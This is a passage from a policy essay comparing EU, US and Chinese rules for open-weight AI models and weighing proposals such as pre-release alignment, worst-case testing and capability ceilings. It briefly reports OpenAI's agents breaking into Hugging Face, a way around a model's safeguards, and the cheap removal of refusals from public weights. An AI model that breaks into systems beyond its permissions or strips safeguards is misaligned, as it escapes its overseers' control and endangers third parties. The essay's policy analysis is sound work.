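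The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary. Open-source developers must publish that summary too, so the open-source exemption may not spare them such requests.

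### Who is responsible after someone modifies the model

Suppose that a firm called Alder publishes a base model the size of Prelude, trained on the same amount of text, under the Apache 2.0 licence and free of charge. A second firm, Birch, aligns the model, publishes the aligned weights and sells a homework tutor that runs on them. Someone else then strips the refusals from Birch's version and uploads the result. (The firms are invented.)

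Alder owes a copyright policy and a training summary. It doesn't owe Birch any documentation, and it has no duty to align the model.

Whether Birch becomes a provider of the model depends on how much Birch changed it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the test is a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission judges case by case. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third rule as the test.

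A third of Alder's computing power is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training. If Birch used two billion tokens, that is about 1/1,700 as much. Birch therefore has no duties as a model provider, but as the maker of a product it must ensure that its tutor tells users they are talking to an AI and marks the text it generates in a way that software can detect. If the tutor also graded exams, it would probably fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027.

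Someone who removes a model's refusals is even further below the threshold. The heaviest fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' tests of filtered models used 300 million tokens, about 11,000 times fewer than the threshold, and removing refusals takes far fewer. A person who does this and only uploads the files, without offering an app, has no obligations as a model provider. Other laws still apply to anyone who uses the model to commit a crime.

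| | Alder's base model, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | A much larger base model, 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Copyright policy and training summary | Both, plus documentation, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Firm that aligns it | Product duties only | Product duties only, unless it uses more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Person who strips it | No duties as a model provider | No duties as a model provider |

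A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, data and computing power, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission. A company that repeated Xiaomi's approach on a very large model, with heavy reinforcement learning on an existing base, might eventually cross the threshold.

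The one-third rule spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork that would be of little use. But it measures how much computing power a modifier used, and ten training examples can affect safety more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The wording on significant change would let the AI Office pursue someone who removed a systemic-risk model's safeguards with very little computing power, since that arguably changes the model's systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so the Office could take that view, but the FAQ suggests it doesn't intend to.

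### American rules

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed indicators, and act if the comparison suggested danger. The Trump administration later dropped Biden's order but also encouraged open models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

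Federal action in 2026 has mostly concerned foreigners' access to models. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after release, because a government export control directive barred anyone who was not a US national from using them. CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic's latest Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The directive could take effect at once because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights at release, foreigners could have kept using copies downloaded before the directive.

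In July the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models over alleged theft of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Members of Congress also proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Taken literally, a kill switch requirement would ban open weights, since no developer can switch off a downloaded copy. A bill could avoid this by covering only copies the developer controls, but then it would not apply to downloaded copies.

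State laws go further than federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a report on each new model they deploy, and releasing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes letting others modify or copy the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Only those who use that much computing power themselves count as developers, so Birch and the person who stripped its model would be outside California's law too. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

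### Chinese rules

China has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the public, but a set of weights is not in itself a service. The most detailed official guidance on open models is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued on 14 September 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the previous version reflected growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

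The committee finds different faults in open and closed models. In closed models, the company alone designs the safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them. In open models, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy. The committee also warns that developers may align a model too little during training for it to follow the rules reliably. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the committee advises that, for open models, developers and open-source communities should work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and agree who is responsible for security.

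The framework is guidance, not law, but Chinese developers still have reason to follow it. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a government research institute, describes a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official at the cyberspace regulator's technical centre says that regular professional testing for poisoned data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails still needs to catch up.

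The draft export controls of 16 October could have more effect on releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, key checkpoints, source code or training methods of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is among the global top ten in public evaluations of performance, use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

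ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model had passed the first threshold, since the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is loose enough that a modest model could meet it by ranking well on a single measure. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

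The controls don't cover technology that is already public, including published weights. ChinaTalk sees this as an incentive to rush out large models before the rule is final. AsiaOne reported in October that open-source exports would also get simplified licensing. The exemption for public technology wouldn't cover a base checkpoint that a developer keeps private after publishing the post-trained model. If the model meets one of the tests, the developer would probably need a licence to release the base later. A Chinese company that intends to publish both versions therefore has a reason to publish them at the same time.

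These controls mainly protect intellectual property and state security. A licensing office could use them to stop a dangerous release, but none of the three tests measures how dangerous a release is.

The compute thresholds put the same model in very different legal positions:

| Rule | Threshold | Model the size of Prelude 9B (about 5 × 10^23) | Largest Chinese models (about 2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
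| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| China, draft export controls | 10^26 FLOP, or either of the other tests | Not covered, unless it is Chinese and in a top ten | Covered only through size or ranking |

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

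The dispute over American policy intensified in late July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, published on 22 July, described the two companies as sharing a position opposed to that of open-model advocates. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that closer scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the largest companies from competition.

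Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published an open letter, also available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

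About two dozen companies and groups signed the letter at first, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined within days, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Both sides have commercial interests, since many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that become more valuable when models are free, and Anthropic earns its money from closed models. The signatories also include EleutherAI, which helped develop the Deep Ignorance filter, so at least some supporters of open weights care about safeguards.

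Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, acting against the large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and requiring pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

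Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects it to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' examples come from cybersecurity, where a defender with the same model can find a flaw and fix it. Amodei could be right about biology and the signatories about cybersecurity, which is a reason to write different rules for each.

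Some critics think that Anthropic's position amounts to a ban on open-weight models. The full headline of Masnick's (2026) *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* adds that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". The criticism has some force, because Anthropic had already asked in June for governments to have the power to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. If regulators used that power based on test results, they would stop some open releases of models that a company could still sell as a monitored service. The number would depend on the threshold they set, and Amodei's post doesn't specify one.

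### Proposals for tiered access

Others propose grading access by what a model can do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects the choice between open and closed. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya argue in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that regulators should look at capability, risk and enforceable controls. They warn that restricting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced models from sophisticated attackers.

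Chinese state media has carried a similar proposal. HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, reprinted from an account of the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes an unnamed policy specialist. Under the proposal, developers would release basic abilities openly and some frontier abilities in a limited way, while high-risk abilities would need access controls and safety evaluation. After release, somebody would also have to handle vulnerability reports, serious incidents and modified versions. The article says a model should be judged by its abilities and risks, not its country of origin, which is close to what Amodei wrote.

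Tiers sort models by capability, so a government that adopted them would still need to measure capability. DeepSeek and Z.ai already sort their own models this way, but neither has to show a regulator how it decided. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for some constraints than for others, as three possible rules for open weights illustrate.

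### Requiring alignment before release

A government could forbid anyone to publish a model that has not had safety training. This would stop a careless company from offering the public a helpful but unaligned chatbot, and it would give small developers who adapt public models a safer starting point. It would also push developers like Z.ai to do more safety training than they did for GLM-5.2. It would not stop a determined attacker, who can remove refusals from public weights for a few dollars.

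Requiring alignment before release would hinder research. Under such a rule, OpenEuroLLM could not have published Prelude 9B when it did, and Ant Group could not have published its Ling-3.0 base checkpoints. A university group with no money for proper post-training might train its model on a few hundred refusals just to comply. Officials would also have to define alignment, and in some countries the definition would include political obedience.

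A lighter version of the rule would let developers publish base models as long as they released an aligned version at the same time. This would keep most of the benefit for ordinary users and only delay researchers' access. Complying would still be too expensive for the smallest developers, so the rule would need an exemption for models with little dangerous knowledge.

Compliance is hard to check reliably, even though an inspector can download the model and send it harmful requests. Developers can train a model to pass a known test, and a model like GLM-5.2, which reacts mainly to stated intentions, would pass or fail depending on how the inspector phrased the requests. The inspection also would not cover the thousands of modified copies.

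The EU has adopted a narrow rule of this kind for products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026, companies may not put an AI system on the market without reasonable measures to stop it from creating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This rule is easier to defend than a general one because almost everybody agrees on the harm and the duty falls on whoever offers the product.

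### Requiring worst-case tests

A government could instead require developers to remove a model's safeguards, train it further in dangerous subjects, and report what it can then do before they publish the weights. On its own, this rule wouldn't stop any release, but it would end the common practice of publishing powerful models without such a report. Software makers and health agencies would also get a warning if the government required the reports early enough.

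A testing rule for base models would have to require tests on a post-trained version. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that its model answers questions badly.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss took specialised staff and more computing power than a university could afford. If the duty began at the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP, it would fall on companies that had already spent heavily on training. But compute is only a rough guide to capability. A developer can make a smaller model good at hacking through post-training, and ChinaTalk points out that counting FLOP understates the capability of models that activate only part of their network for each token. A quick screening test for every model above a much lower line, with the full test only for those that score well, would catch more of the capable models below the EU's line at little cost.

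This rule is unusually easy to check after an open-weight release, because anyone with the skill can repeat the test on the same files. A company that reported results from a weak test would risk embarrassment within weeks. Before release, the regulator would need a private copy of the weights. It would also need to know how hard the developer had tried, since half-hearted fine-tuning can make a model look safer than it is. An outside review, like METR's of OpenAI's method, is one way to find out. Government testers such as CAISI and UK AISI could also run the fine-tuning themselves, but most governments lack the staff and computing power for that.

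### Setting a capability ceiling

The third rule would ban publishing the weights of any model above a fixed level of dangerous ability. It is the only one of the three that could keep an ability from a skilled attacker, and only if no comparable weights were already public. It would also help companies resist commercial pressure to publish, since their domestic competitors would have to hold back too.

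It would also have the greatest drawbacks. A ceiling on hacking would take the best open models away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 after a break-in. Safety researchers would lose access to the models most worth studying, unless companies let them work on the weights privately. It would favour companies that sell hosted models, as Sacks and the lawyers at Mishcon de Reya warn. A ceiling on biology would have much smaller drawbacks, because few legitimate users need a downloadable model that can help make a virus more dangerous, and developers can reduce that ability by filtering the training data.

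The ceiling is also the hardest of the three rules to check. Officials would need a test that tracks real danger, and GLM-5.3's conflicting scores on two hacking benchmarks show how hard it is to choose one. A ceiling on computing power or parameters would be much easier to enforce, but it would miss small models that are dangerous and block large ones that are harmless. For base models, a regulator would also have to set the ceiling low enough to allow for later gains from post-training.

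Timing matters more for this rule than for the others. A fine for publishing a model above the ceiling would punish the company but leave the weights in circulation, so regulators would have to approve models before release. This would require a licensing system, with delays and appeals, and the signatories of the July letter would call it the premature restriction they oppose.

A single country's ceiling would apply only to its own developers, and its citizens could still download a stronger model from abroad. Amodei accepts that even a testing rule would have to include China to work, and he thinks cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from a pandemic. Agreement on hacking seems less likely because the American and Chinese governments both want that ability themselves. China's state security minister wrote in September that American models could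 endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American officials have the same worry about Chinese models.
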